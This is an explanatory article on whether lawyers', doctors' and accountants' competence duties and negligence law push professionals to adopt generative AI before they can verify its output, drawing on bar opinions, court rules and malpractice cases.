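# Technological competence duties and the adoption of AI before professionals can verify it

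## What competence, standard of care and verification mean

Technological competence is the part of a professional's duty of competence that concerns understanding the benefits and risks of technology relevant to their work. Most American states have added it to their rules for lawyers since 2013. Doctors, accountants and other licensed professionals have general duties of competence that extend to the equipment and software they use. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, has made the subject contentious. Some legal writers hold that declining to use AI may one day breach the duty. Others fear that the duty, together with pressure from clients, employers and rivals, leads professionals to adopt AI before they can reliably check its work.

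A lawyer who practises alone in New York might have until Friday to file a brief opposing a motion to dismiss her client's case. Her legal research service has just added an AI assistant that can find precedents and draft an argument in a few minutes. The vendor gives no error rate, and she has no figure of her own. She knows that such assistants sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible output with no basis in fact, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. If she researches by hand, she will spend hours that her client would rather not pay for, and she may miss a precedent. If she uses the assistant, she may put something false in front of a judge.

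Her position was ordinary in 2026. Established legal technology companies spent the year building AI into their products at record pace, according to *2026 Year in Review* (Black, 2026). Since 1 June, a New York court rule has allowed lawyers to prepare court papers with AI without disclosing it, provided that they review the papers carefully (New York Unified Court System, 2026, *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule*). The state's bar association has told lawyers not to bill clients for the time that AI saves or the time spent learning a new tool, Law360 reported in *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*, so she can't charge for an evening spent getting to know the assistant. She also has no one to ask. In a large firm, a partner convenes a working group, IT security reviews the vendor's agreement and the general counsel drafts a policy. Walter (2026)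 objected in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw* that bar guidance on AI almost always assumes such staff, while a solo lawyer has to do all of those jobs herself.

### Who governs a licensed profession

A licensing authority decides who may practise and can take the licence away. For American lawyers this is usually the state's highest court, which adopts rules of professional conduct and leaves disciplinary agencies to enforce them. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national membership body, drafts Model Rules that have no force in a state until that state adopts them. Breaking a rule does not always lead to punishment. Under the rules published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, a breach is grounds for starting the disciplinary process, and any sanction depends on factors such as how wilful and serious the breach was and whether the lawyer had broken rules before. Medical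 and accountancy boards do similar work for their professions.

Courts, by contrast, decide whether a client should receive damages for harm that a professional's negligence caused. Under the rules on the North Dakota Courts site, breaking a conduct rule should not in itself give a client a claim, or even a presumption that the lawyer breached a legal duty, but the violation may be evidence in the client's case. Mere negligence is generally not enough for disbarment, though gross carelessness with a client's interests is a ground for discipline, according to *The Fate of Comment 8* (Rosenof, 2022). So if the New York lawyer files an invented citation and her opponent catches it at once, she may face discipline even though her client has lost nothing. If she misses a real precedent through ordinary carelessness and the client loses the case, she may owe damages but face no discipline.

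Insurers and clients set terms by contract. A malpractice insurer chooses which risks to cover and at what price. A client may require more than the conduct rules do. For example, Maute (2014), in *Facing 21st Century Realities*, points to an ABA comment on confidentiality under which a client may require special security measures that the rule itself does not. A large company can also write into its engagement letters that its outside lawyers must use AI, or must not. Such terms bind only the people who agree to them, but a client can change them in its next contract, whereas states take years to adopt a change to the conduct rules.

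### The duty of competence and comment 8

The professional duty of competence requires a practitioner to have the knowledge, skill and care that the work needs. Under the ABA's Model Rule 1.1, a lawyer "shall provide competent representation to a client". Technology appears in comment 8, one of the official notes that explain how to read the rule, rather than in the rule itself.

The ABA appointed a Commission on Ethics 20/20 in 2009 to study how technology and globalisation were changing legal practice. Rosenof traces the drafting. The Commission's first proposal, in May 2011, asked lawyers to follow changes in the law and continue their education, but did not mention technology. A revised draft that September added "the benefits and risks associated with technology". Some lawyers objected that the draft might ask more of them than they could deliver, and that it gave no guidance on how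 much they had to know. The ABA's House of Delegates approved the comment in August 2012, with the phrase narrowed to "relevant technology". The rule itself did not change, as Ambrogi (2012) noted in *With new ABA ethics rule, there's no more hiding from technology*.

The Commission had fairly basic technology in mind. Lawyers were giving advice by email and keeping client secrets on laptops, phones and remote servers, and the Commission wanted them to know the dangers. Its 2012 report gave the example of a lawyer who could not use email or create an electronic document. The wording is loose enough to cover much more, partly by design. One member of the Commission has suggested that the drafters kept it vague so that a lawyer's tools could change over time, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Being a Competent Lawyer in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

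The comment's force is less clear than its wide adoption suggests. Forty states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico have adopted it in some form, according to LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*. But Maute points out that regulators can discipline a lawyer only for breaking the text of a rule, not a comment. In California, comments "are not a basis for imposing discipline", according to the State Bar of California's *Purpose and Function of the Rules of Professional Conduct (Rule 1.0)*. When the same bar considered changes to its conduct rules on AI in 2026, it again proposed revising only the comments, the Daily Journal reported. Rosenof notes that Rule 1.1 uses "shall" while comment 8 uses "should", which she reads as a recommendation, although West Virginia changed the word to "must".

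Lawyers also disagree about whether Comment 8 created a new duty. Johnson (2020), in *Navigating Technology Competence in Transactional Practice*, calls it a new requirement. Rosenof reports that the drafters thought they were only spelling out a duty already in the rule. If the drafters are right, lawyers in states without the comment owe the same duty, and regulators need no new rule to apply it to AI. Comment 8 may then matter more in civil court than in disciplinary proceedings. Maute expected regulators to be lenient with lawyers who were slow to adopt technology, but thought the new language could significantly affect high-stakes negligence suits where courts use the comments to define a lawyer's duty.

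### Standard of care and custom

The standard of care is the level of care a court expects of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same field. Falling below it is negligence. A judge or jury determines the standard after the harm has happened, usually with the help of expert witnesses from the same profession, whereas a state writes its conduct rules in advance.

Those witnesses testify largely about custom, meaning what practitioners ordinarily do. Custom is evidence of the standard of care, and its weight varies between professions and courts. Custom also changes. In 2009 a Florida appeal court, in a case that Rosenof cites, observed that lawyers were expected to use computer-assisted legal research, which judges, lawyers and law students had come to treat as standard. A generation earlier, a careful lawyer could have done that research in a library.

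Standard-of-care drift is a change in the standard that comes from many practitioners changing their practice, whether or not evidence shows the new practice to be better. They may take up a tool because studies show that it works, or because their competitors have it. Custom can also affect disciplinary duties. New Hampshire's ethics committee, worried that comment 8 required too much of busy lawyers, wrote that a lawyer should keep reasonably abreast of the technology that she and "lawyers similarly situated" use. The committee meant this as a concession, and it is one while her peers use little technology, but it requires more of her once they all use AI.

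### Verification

Verification is checking that an AI tool, or a particular output, is correct enough for the task, by a method that would reveal an error if there were one. Much of what people call checking does not meet that last condition. If the New York lawyer asks the assistant whether its citations are real, she learns little, because a false "yes" is quite possible. Looking up each case in a court database will show her whether it exists, but she has to read it to find out whether it supports her argument. She also needs a separate search to find any precedent the assistant left out. A competent check therefore goes well beyond looking for hallucinations and requires a person's own legal reasoning and judgement. *Duty of Competence & Generative AI* (2025) takes the same position.

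*Generative AI and the Duty of Competence Conundrum* (Choi and Kalogjera-Sackellares, 2025) leaves open how much of this checking the duty of competence requires. New York's 2026 court rule answers part of that question, for papers that lawyers file in the state's courts.

Checking a tool is different from checking one of its outputs. A lawyer can test an AI assistant to estimate how often it makes mistakes on work like hers, but a small trial gives only a rough estimate. If she asks it thirty questions whose answers she knows, an assistant that gets one question in twenty wrong would still answer them all correctly about one time in five. If it made errors in citations at the same rate, independently of each other, a brief with twenty citations would contain at least one bad citation nearly two times in three. She therefore still has to read the cited cases after a trial with no mistakes,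 and she learns little about the next brief from checking the cases in this one.

### Understanding, checking and using

A professional might owe any of three duties regarding an AI tool, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as one.

A duty to understand a tool concerns what a lawyer knows, and comment 8 on its face is a duty of this sort. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the personal injury case that made legal hallucinations famous, a lawyer filed a brief with precedents that his opponents could not find, and explained that he had not thought ChatGPT capable of inventing cases. He failed to understand the tool and then failed to check its output. A lawyer can meet this duty without using the tool, for example by reading about it or taking a course and then deciding against it. She can also rely on someone else's understanding. In 2014 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused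 to accept technological incompetence as an excuse for misconduct in disclosing evidence, and suggested that lawyers who cannot master the technology should hire someone who can. New York's version of comment 8 is narrower still, since it covers only technology that the lawyer already uses.

A duty to check covers what a professional does with an AI tool's output, so it applies only when she uses the tool. The New York court rule, for example, imposes no duty on a lawyer who writes her brief without AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise puts competent use and verification under separate guidelines.

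A professional breaches a duty to use a technology by not using it. Some such duties already exist. In 2008 the Kansas Supreme Court suspended a lawyer for three months for failing to represent a client competently, after the lawyer tried to file on paper in a federal bankruptcy court that had made electronic filing compulsory. People who predict a duty to use AI usually claim that it will arise without a court order. Ed Walters, in a 2019 article that Rosenof discusses, argued that lawyers will soon have a professional responsibility to use AI as work done with it overtakes work done without it. If a court agreed and a client had suffered harm, the result would be non-use liability, which is legal responsibility for harm caused by not using a tool that a competent practitioner would have used.

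The same three duties apply outside law. A radiologist whose hospital has bought software that marks suspicious areas on scans ought to know which patients and machines the maker tested it on. If she relies on it, she ought to compare its marks with her own reading. These two duties do not settle whether she would be negligent to read scans without it.

In practice these distinctions are less clear. Canadian rules ask lawyers to understand and be able to use the technology relevant to their practice, at a level that depends on what is reasonably available to them. A lawyer can have that ability without using it. Hull & Hull's *The Evolving Duty of Technological Competence*, a law firm's article, says it is not yet clear whether the duty includes familiarity with generative AI, but calls learning such technology crucial. The Alabama State Bar went further in 2026 with an opinion that encourages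 lawyers to use AI, as Law360 reported in *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, deals mostly with how to use generative AI responsibly.

Comment 8 asks lawyers to know a technology's benefits as well as its risks, so a duty to understand it can shift towards a duty to use it. Once the New York lawyer knows that the assistant tends to find precedents she would miss, she may have to defend leaving it switched off. But if nobody can tell her the error rate, she does not yet understand the risk, and the comment gives her a reason to wait.

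### The argument in five premises

The worry about premature adoption rests on five claims, each of which could turn out to be false.

1. Competence duties press professionals towards using AI. Evidence that regulators and courts accept a reasoned decision not to use it, and that professionals know they do, would refute this.
2. Clients and rivals press them the same way. This fails if clients mostly forbid AI or do not care about it, and if professionals who hold back lose no work.
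3. Reliable verification comes later, or costs more, than the pressure allows. A method that catches the errors that matter, is ready when the tool arrives and leaves most of the time saving intact would refute it.
4. So adoption runs ahead of verification. Records showing that professionals ordinarily check AI work, by methods that would reveal its errors, before they rely on it would count decisively against this.
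5. Once use is common, the law treats it as the standard, which makes it hard to reverse. The counter-evidence would be courts that excuse professionals who depart from a common but unproven practice, or professions that quickly drop a popular tool when the evidence turns against it.

When AI output is slow to check, pressure to adopt AI puts adoption ahead of verification only if it changes what professionals do. A professional may ignore the pressure, or may use the tool and still check everything the slow way, losing the hours she hoped to save. A strict duty to check weakens the pressure to adopt, since the more checking a lawyer must do, the less she gains from the tool. A standard of care that comes to require AI is a problem only if the tools are not good enough. If they are, the law would be requiring lawyers to use something that helps their clients.

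## Whether competence rules require professionals to use AI

American lawyers' competence rules do not currently require them to use generative AI, and neither do the main ethics codes for doctors and accountants. They do require professionals who use it to understand it and check its work. Still, some bar bodies have suggested that a duty to use it may come, and the ABA set out the likely conditions for one in Formal Opinion 512.

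### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The ABA's ethics committee published an opinion in July 2024 explaining how the existing Model Rules apply to generative AI. State regulators can draw on such opinions but do not have to follow them.

The committee wrote that lawyers need not become AI experts but must have a "reasonable understanding" of what the specific tool they use can and cannot do. A lawyer may acquire that understanding herself or rely on someone who has it, and she must keep it up to date because the tools change quickly. The committee suggested reading about legal AI products, attending courses and consulting people who know the technology. It did not say whether a reasonable understanding includes knowing the tool's error rate. The New York lawyer whose vendor gives her no error rate could argue that she meets the standard because she knows that assistants like hers sometimes invent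 cases and sometimes miss real ones, even though she doesn't know how often.

The committee also said that a lawyer who relies on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent review could breach Rule 1.1, and that the appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has already read a smaller set herself and found the AI's summaries of them accurate, she does not necessarily have to read the rest.

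The example is sensible, but the committee did not say how large the smaller set should be. Suppose she has 500 contracts, checks the summaries of 20 at random and finds no errors. She can then be 95% confident only that the tool gets fewer than about 14% of summaries wrong, so more than sixty of the other 480 could still be wrong. If she checked 100 and found no errors, the limit would fall to about 3%.

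The committee also thought that a tool designed for legal work might need less review, particularly where a lawyer's earlier experience with it gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it. Experience gives her that basis only if she checked the earlier results. For example, a lawyer who has used an AI assistant for a year without checking for missing precedents doesn't know how often it omits them.

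Some work falls outside this sliding scale. Lawyers may not rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that requires a lawyer's personal judgement. The Florida Bar has proposed a similar limit for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. Under its draft advisory opinion, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that requires a lawyer's judgement (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). A duty to use AI could hardly extend to tasks that lawyers must not delegate to it.

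The committee pointed out that lawyers had made other technologies, such as email and computerised legal research, part of ordinary practice. It thought it conceivable that they would eventually have to use generative AI to complete certain tasks competently. Until then, it said, a lawyer should know enough about the relevant tools to make an informed decision about using them, with her client's interests in mind. It repeated a point from an earlier ABA opinion on outsourcing, that different lawyers can do the same task competently by different means.

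The ABA accepts a lawyer's reasoned decision not to use AI, which counts against the claim that competence duties press lawyers towards it. But she can't simply ignore AI, and the ABA committee expects her to reconsider her decision as the technology improves.

### The four conditions for a duty to use AI

In footnote 22, the committee said lawyers would probably not be expected to use generative AI routinely until the profession accepted the tools more widely, the tools had a record of reliable results, lawyers could afford them, and there was strong demand from clients who saw them as a way to save time or money.

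Of the four factors, only the record of reliable results concerns whether the tools work. Skilled salespeople and lower prices could do much to bring about the other three.

Read strictly, the footnote still protects a cautious lawyer. The committee suggested that all four conditions would be needed, so a popular, cheap tool that clients like would not create a duty if it had no record of reliable results. But reliability is much harder to observe than the other three conditions. A regulator can count subscriptions, compare prices and read clients' instructions, but the committee did not say who would keep the record of results, which tasks it should cover or how few errors would count as reliable.

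Some errors would also never enter such a record. Opposing counsel will probably notice an invented case, but often nobody notices when the AI misses a precedent. A tool could therefore seem reliable because its users do not check it thoroughly. Regulators may also treat wide acceptance as evidence of reliability, reasoning that lawyers would not keep paying for a tool that did not work, but this assumes that lawyers can tell whether it works.

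In the following footnote, the committee observed that the rule against unreasonable fees, together with market forces, may influence lawyers to choose new technology over slower methods. This influence does not depend on any of the four conditions, so a lawyer could feel pressure to use even a tool with no track record.

### New York

Three months before the ABA's opinion, an AI task force of the New York State Bar Association (2024) used stronger language. Its discussion of competence opens by warning that a "refusal to use technology that makes legal work more accurate and efficient may ...". Gatto, in *NY State Bar Association Joins Florida and California on AI Ethics Guidance*, noted that some lawyers were avoiding AI and took the warning to suggest that refusing to use it might be an ethical violation.

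The sentence supports that reading less than it first seems to. The task force was quoting an article that Nicole Yamane wrote in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Her warning is about technology that makes legal work both more accurate and more efficient, so a lawyer must know how accurate a tool is to tell whether the warning applies to it. The task force next cited New York's narrower version of comment 8, which does not cover a lawyer who has never used generative AI.

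The rest of the report gives lawyers little reason to think that they must use AI. The task force warned against "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology can solve every social or political problem. It told lawyers not to use a tool until they are competent with it if they do not understand it and cannot get help from someone who does. *New York State Bar Association Warns That AI Must Not Compromise Attorney-Client* (Alexander, 2024) shows that the association led with the danger to client confidences when it publicised the report.

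Two provisions in the task force's guidelines apply to lawyers who do not use AI. Under the diligence provision, lawyers should consider whether AI would make them more effective for their client. Much like the ABA's informed decision, this is a duty only to consider AI. Under the fees provision, a lawyer's failure to use AI may count in deciding whether her fee was reasonable if AI would have made the work substantially more efficient. She can satisfy this provision by charging less, so she does not have to use AI, but she may have to absorb the cost of working without it.

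Part 161, New York's court rule of June 2026, permits lawyers to use AI in preparing court papers but does not require it. Under the rule, which comes from the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), this use "should not be prohibited" so long as people meet the duties that already apply to anyone who files court papers.

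Part 161 also demands less than the New York State Unified Court System (2026) suggested in a notice to lawyers, which said that the new rule requires careful, independent review of AI-assisted papers. The order puts that requirement in a model rule, printed in an appendix, which courts may choose to adopt. Where a court has adopted it, a lawyer who uses AI must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations and review the paper carefully. By signing the paper, she certifies that she has done so and that it contains no fabricated material.

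The New York lawyer therefore owes these duties on Friday only if her judge requires them. But by signing the brief, she certifies that it contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous legal argument, so she could be sanctioned for citing an invented case even if her judge has no AI rule.

The review in the model rule is narrower than full verification. A lawyer could satisfy it by confirming that each authority exists and contains the words she quotes. The rule does not specifically address real cases that do not support her argument or precedents that the AI assistant missed, although her general duties of competence cover both.

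The guidelines that the New York State Bar Association approved on 31 October 2026 follow the same pattern. Guideline 1A covers competent use of AI tools, Guideline 1B covers bias, reliability and "consequential uses", and Guideline 3A covers verification as part of diligence. By treating reliability separately from competent use, the association recognised that a lawyer can be skilled with a tool that is not good enough for the task. *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (Katz, 2026) reports that the association's stated aims were to avoid the unauthorised practice of law, keep legal decisions in human hands and reduce bias. None of these aims requires more lawyers to use AI.

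According to *New York Bar Tells Lawyers*, an article by the privacy software company Captain Compliance, the guidelines interpret New York's conduct rules without amending them. Departing from a guideline is a violation only if the lawyer's conduct also breaches the rule that the guideline interprets.

### California and other states

In August 2025, the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider incorporating principles from its practical guidance on generative AI into the official comments on the state's conduct rules, and to consider whether anything more is needed for AI agents. The guidance, reprinted in *Selected State Bar Guidance and Opinions*, describes generative AI as a tool with wide uses for lawyers in firms of every size and advises them to understand its risks and benefits.

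The State Bar of California's ethics committee has drafted comments on six rules. A first round of public comment closed on 4 May 2026. According to the State Bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee then revised its proposals on competence, communication with clients and confidentiality, and left those on candour to courts, managers' responsibilities and the supervision of assistants unchanged. A second round closed on 6 August. As of early December, the State Bar's *Public Comment* page listed a further round on the AI amendments, open until 12 January 2027.

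In the second-round text, most of the new duties concern checking. A lawyer must exercise professional judgement about every aspect of her use of technology, including inputs and outputs. If she cites legal authorities to a client or another party, she must verify that they exist and are accurate. If she cites them to a court, she must also ensure that none is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. This goes further than New York's model rule, because it would cover a real case that the AI had misdescribed. The text does not mention authorities that the AI left out.

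Other proposals concern supervision and confidentiality. Managing lawyers would have to make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI. Under the confidentiality proposal, a lawyer could "reveal" a client's information by putting it into an AI system if doing so creates a substantial risk that someone will use it in a way that conflicts with the lawyer's duty to keep it secret. None of the six proposals covers a lawyer who decides against using AI. All six would appear in comments to the rules, so regulators would still have to rely on the rules themselves to discipline anyone.

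Alabama's formal opinion encourages lawyers to use AI but cautions them to be open with clients about it so that they do not inflate their bills, Law360 reported. The opinion does not require lawyers to use AI. A writer in the State Bar of Michigan's journal warned that relying too heavily on AI without adequately verifying its output may breach the duties of diligence, candour and supervision. A New York City Bar Association committee called for a national framework in the Model Rules because AI "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

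A lawyer can avoid most of these duties by not using AI. By Walter's count, Opinion 512 gives lawyers a checklist of about a dozen items to complete before they choose a tool, including vendor checks, training records and a written policy. For a lawyer who practises alone, the easiest way to comply may be to avoid AI, whereas the argument about premature adoption predicts that competence duties will push lawyers to use it too early.

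### Doctors and accountants

The American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics come a little closer to a duty to use new methods. They require doctors to "continue to study, apply, and advance scientific knowledge", and so to act on what they learn, whereas comment 8 only requires lawyers to keep abreast of changes. But a new AI tool is not in itself scientific knowledge, so the principle would most plausibly apply once good studies had shown that the tool helps patients.

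The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted guidance on AI in April 2024. Under the guidance, doctors are responsible for how they use AI and are expected to be able to explain their decisions. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should have her own rationale, and without one she may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she departs from the recommendation, she should record why and be prepared to defend the decision if the patient does badly.

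The guidance therefore does not require a doctor to use the tool, but a doctor who does use it must account for what it recommends. If a hospital's software marks an area that a radiologist thinks is harmless, she has to record her reasons for disagreeing, which she would not have to do if she had read the scan unaided. Some doctors will find it easier to order another test. When a hospital builds AI into the system that its doctors have to use, the decision to use it may not have been theirs.

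Accountants have the clearest requirement to consider testing before they rely on a tool. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants publishes a code that national accountancy bodies adopt or adapt. Under revisions that took effect in December 2024, an accountant who intends to use the output of technology must determine whether it is appropriate for the intended purpose. The factors to consider include whether the technology has been properly tested and evaluated for that purpose, and whether the accountant can understand and explain it or has access to an expert who can. The code also lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, among the biases that can distort judgement.

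Another factor in the accountants' code is whether using the technology for the purpose is generally accepted. An accountant who finds no test results could therefore point to what other firms do, although the code does not permit her to substitute that for testing. Like the lawyers' rules, the code does not require her to use the technology.

### Testing the arguments on the rules' wording

The case for a duty to use AI rests mainly on Rule 1.1, which defines competence to include the thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation. On this view, a lawyer who does not use a helpful AI tool may not be thorough enough, and under comment 8 cannot use ignorance of what the tool can do as an excuse.

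The wording supports this argument only for some tasks. Rule 1.1 concerns the quality of the representation and does not prescribe methods. A lawyer who finds every important precedent by hand has represented her client competently, whatever software she used. The argument is stronger where a person cannot do the job properly without help. Suppose an opponent hands over two million emails six weeks before trial. Reading them at one a minute would take more than 33,000 hours. The lawyer needs software to sort them, and if generative AI clearly sorted them better than older programs, Rule 1.1 might well require it. The ABA committee seems to have had something like this in mind when it wrote about "certain tasks".

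Others argue that current AI tools barely fit the rules. A lawyer has to protect her client's secrets, supervise any help she receives and exercise her own judgement, and using AI makes each of these harder. The New York task force's 2024 guidelines say that lawyers must ensure that AI-produced work is accurate and complete. If that means checking whether the AI missed anything, the lawyer would have to repeat the research, and there would be little point in using AI. The task force also thought that AI programs that give legal advice without a human lawyer arguably break the rules on unauthorised practice.

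This argument does not justify a general prohibition. The confidentiality rule requires reasonable efforts to prevent disclosure, which a lawyer can make by choosing a vendor that keeps client data separate and does not train on it. The supervision rule requires appropriate oversight. Lawyers already rely on junior colleagues who make mistakes, and the ABA's contract example allows a lawyer to rely on summaries of documents that she has not read. The argument does hold against tools that expose client information, against agents that negotiate or take depositions by themselves, and wherever a lawyer has no practical way to find the errors that matter.

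Advocates who say a lawyer must use an AI tool for a task have to show that it does the task better than she would without it, while sceptics who say she must not use it have to show that she cannot catch enough of its mistakes. Both need the tool's error rate for that task. Without it, neither can make their case from the rules, and the decision remains up to the lawyer's judgement, as the ABA committee said.

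Regulators are also more likely to discipline lawyers for using AI badly than for not using it. If a lawyer cites a case that AI invented, the citation is in the court file under her name, and her opponent has every reason to point it out. A lawyer who misses a precedent because she worked by hand leaves no such evidence, and a regulator who found out would still have to show that she had been incompetent. The rules as written therefore give a cautious lawyer more reason to avoid AI than to adopt it. Their only pressure to adopt it comes through fees and through warnings like New York's, in which a busy lawyer may forget the words "more accurate".

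## When failing to use AI counts as negligence

To win a negligence claim against a professional for not using AI, a client or patient must prove that a competent practitioner would have used it and that using it would have prevented the harm. Most of the relevant principles come from English and American cases about older tools and treatments, including tugboat radios and eye tests. The cases differ mainly in how far professionals can defend themselves by showing that their peers work the same way.

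### Common practice as a defence

English courts give great weight to what other professionals do. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors disagree with it. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) shows that English judges applied this direction with few exceptions for the next forty years. The practice does not have to be the most common one, so if most radiologists used AI to read scans but a smaller group of responsible radiologists did not, a member of the smaller group would have a defence.

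The House of Lords qualified this test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. Nurses twice called the senior paediatric registrar, Dr Horn, but she did not come. Patrick then had a cardiac arrest that left him with severe brain damage, and he later died. The health authority admitted that Dr Horn should have attended or sent someone else. A breathing tube would have prevented the cardiac arrest, but she testified that she would not have inserted one even if she had come. Patrick's mother therefore had to prove that not inserting a tube would have been negligent. Five experts said any competent doctor would have used one, and three said using one would have been inappropriate.

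The trial judge had some sympathy with the argument that the tube was the safe option, but he did not think it was his place to choose between two groups of distinguished experts. The Lords upheld his decision. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a judge could disregard expert opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all", but that this would very seldom be right. He noted that inserting the tube would have meant anaesthetising and ventilating a small child.

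Lord Browne-Wilkinson mentioned two cases in which judges had rejected a profession's usual practice. In *Hucks v Cole* (1968), a doctor did not give a patient penicillin although he knew that her septic skin contained organisms that could cause septicaemia. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same, but the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence. Lord Justice Sachs said that courts must look closely at such gaps in practice, particularly where a doctor could avoid the risk easily and cheaply. The other case, *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master*, was about legal practice in Hong Kong. *The Bolam Test Lives On* suggests that judges, being lawyers, feel more able to condemn the habits of lawyers than those of doctors. If so, a solicitor who refuses to use a proven AI tool is less protected than a radiologist by the fact that colleagues also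 refuse.

Bolam is still the main test for doctors. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court used it to decide which alternative treatments a doctor must discuss with a patient. She does not have to mention a treatment that she considers unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion agrees with her. If judges extended this reasoning to diagnostic tools, she could decline to mention an AI second opinion under the same condition.

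### Trades and specialties that were too slow

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off the New Jersey coast. The owners of the coal sued. The Second Circuit held in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) that the tugs were at fault because they had no working radio receivers. With them, the crews could have heard the forecast and sheltered in the Delaware Breakwater.

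The tugs' owner could point out that most of the trade did without radios. According to the abridged opinion in Whitney's *Case brief*, only one towing line supplied them, and the crews' own sets were broken. Judge Learned Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what care requires. But he found no custom to overrule, because some tugs had radios and others did not. He also found that a suitable set cost little and was reasonably reliable if kept in repair.

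Hand had unusually good evidence that a radio would have made a difference. Another tow on the same route got the morning forecast and took shelter, and three more followed it. The masters of two of those three testified, and both had also heard a forecast, although they were partly copying the first tow.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington went further and held ophthalmologists negligent even though they had followed their profession's usual practice. Barbara Helling had seen them for years about her contact lenses. When they finally tested her eye pressure in 1968, she was 32 and had lost almost all her peripheral vision to glaucoma. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people of that age had the disease. The court decided the question itself instead of leaving it to a jury,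 reasoning that the test was inexpensive and harmless, involved no judgement, and would certainly have detected the disease.

In a concurrence, Judge Robert Utter agreed with the result but thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call doctors careless when they had taken all the usual precautions. In his view, the court was really imposing something close to strict liability (liability without fault) because the doctors were better placed than the patient to bear the loss.

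The majority did not consider false alarms. Suppose the test wrongly flagged one healthy patient in a hundred. Testing 25,000 younger patients would find one case of glaucoma and send about 250 healthy people for further tests. That may still be worthwhile for a cheap test and an irreversible disease. But an AI tool that flags possible tumours could lead to biopsies for healthy people, which are more harmful than further eye tests, and its users have to judge which flags to believe. A patient who relied on *Helling* to sue a radiologist for not using AI would have to show that the case applies despite both differences.

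### The American Law Institute's new standard

The American Law Institute (ALI), an independent body, publishes restatements of the law, which judges often cite although they are not binding. Under its older restatements, a doctor's standard of care came from the customary practices of her profession. In 2024 the ALI finalised a restatement of medical malpractice under which custom informs the standard but does not determine it, as UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.1* explains. According to Epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025), reasonable care is now the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances, and a jury may find that a customary practice falls short of it.

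Peters (2024), who advised the drafters and strongly supports the new standard, argued in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that the change was smaller than it looked. By 2000, he found, twelve American jurisdictions had expressly stopped relying on custom and nine others had endorsed a "reasonable physician" standard. Many of the remaining courts let experts testify about what was acceptable without asking what most doctors did, which experts often do not know.

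Peters objected to judging doctors by custom because much of medicine has little evidence behind it. One prescription in five is for a use that regulators have not approved, and most of those uses have no supporting research. Cancer surgeons were once so sure of the radical mastectomy that they blocked trials of it for decades, and it turned out to be worthless. Peters also thought custom penalised doctors who adopted good new methods early. A doctor who tries a promising AI tool before her colleagues do could be penalised in the same way.

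The new standard makes it easier to sue doctors who refuse a proven tool or adopt a popular one that does not work. It gives more weight to clinical guidelines. Sharma, McKenna and Brenner (2025), in *The Evolving Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, note that following a guideline can be a defence, while departing from one is not necessarily negligent. But states may adopt the restatement slowly or only in part, and Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expected many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

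The change also covers only health care. Under the ALI's separate restatement on lawyers, which Peters cites, normal professional practice defines the ordinary standard of care. If the New York lawyer's client sued her for not using the AI assistant, a court that followed this restatement would look mainly at what other lawyers do.

### How standard-of-care drift works

Standard-of-care drift occurs when many practitioners change what they do and courts then judge the same conduct differently as a result. A court that looked only at how many radiologists used a tool could not tell whether they had adopted it because trials showed that it found more cancers or because it came free with their scanner.

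As more professionals adopt a tool, relying on it can become acceptable before failing to use it becomes negligent. Suppose a specialty has 100 radiologists, five of whom use an AI tool that nobody has tested properly. If one of the five misses a tumour because she trusted the tool, she may struggle to show that a responsible body of radiologists would have done the same. Once fifty use it, she can show this easily and so has a defence, even though the tool has not changed.

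Bolam therefore does little to stop professionals from citing an untested tool's popularity to excuse using it, but far more to stop that popularity from making the tool compulsory. Even when 95 of the 100 use it, the other five are not negligent merely because the majority disagrees with them, provided they still count as a responsible body.

Courts that define the standard by custom are the most open to drift. Peters cites *Seifert v. Balink*, a 2017 Wisconsin decision under which customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". Where judges follow that reasoning, the five remaining radiologists risk being found negligent because the other 95 use the tool. They cannot defend themselves by showing that nobody has tested the tool, though in some American states they could still argue that they belong to a respectable minority.

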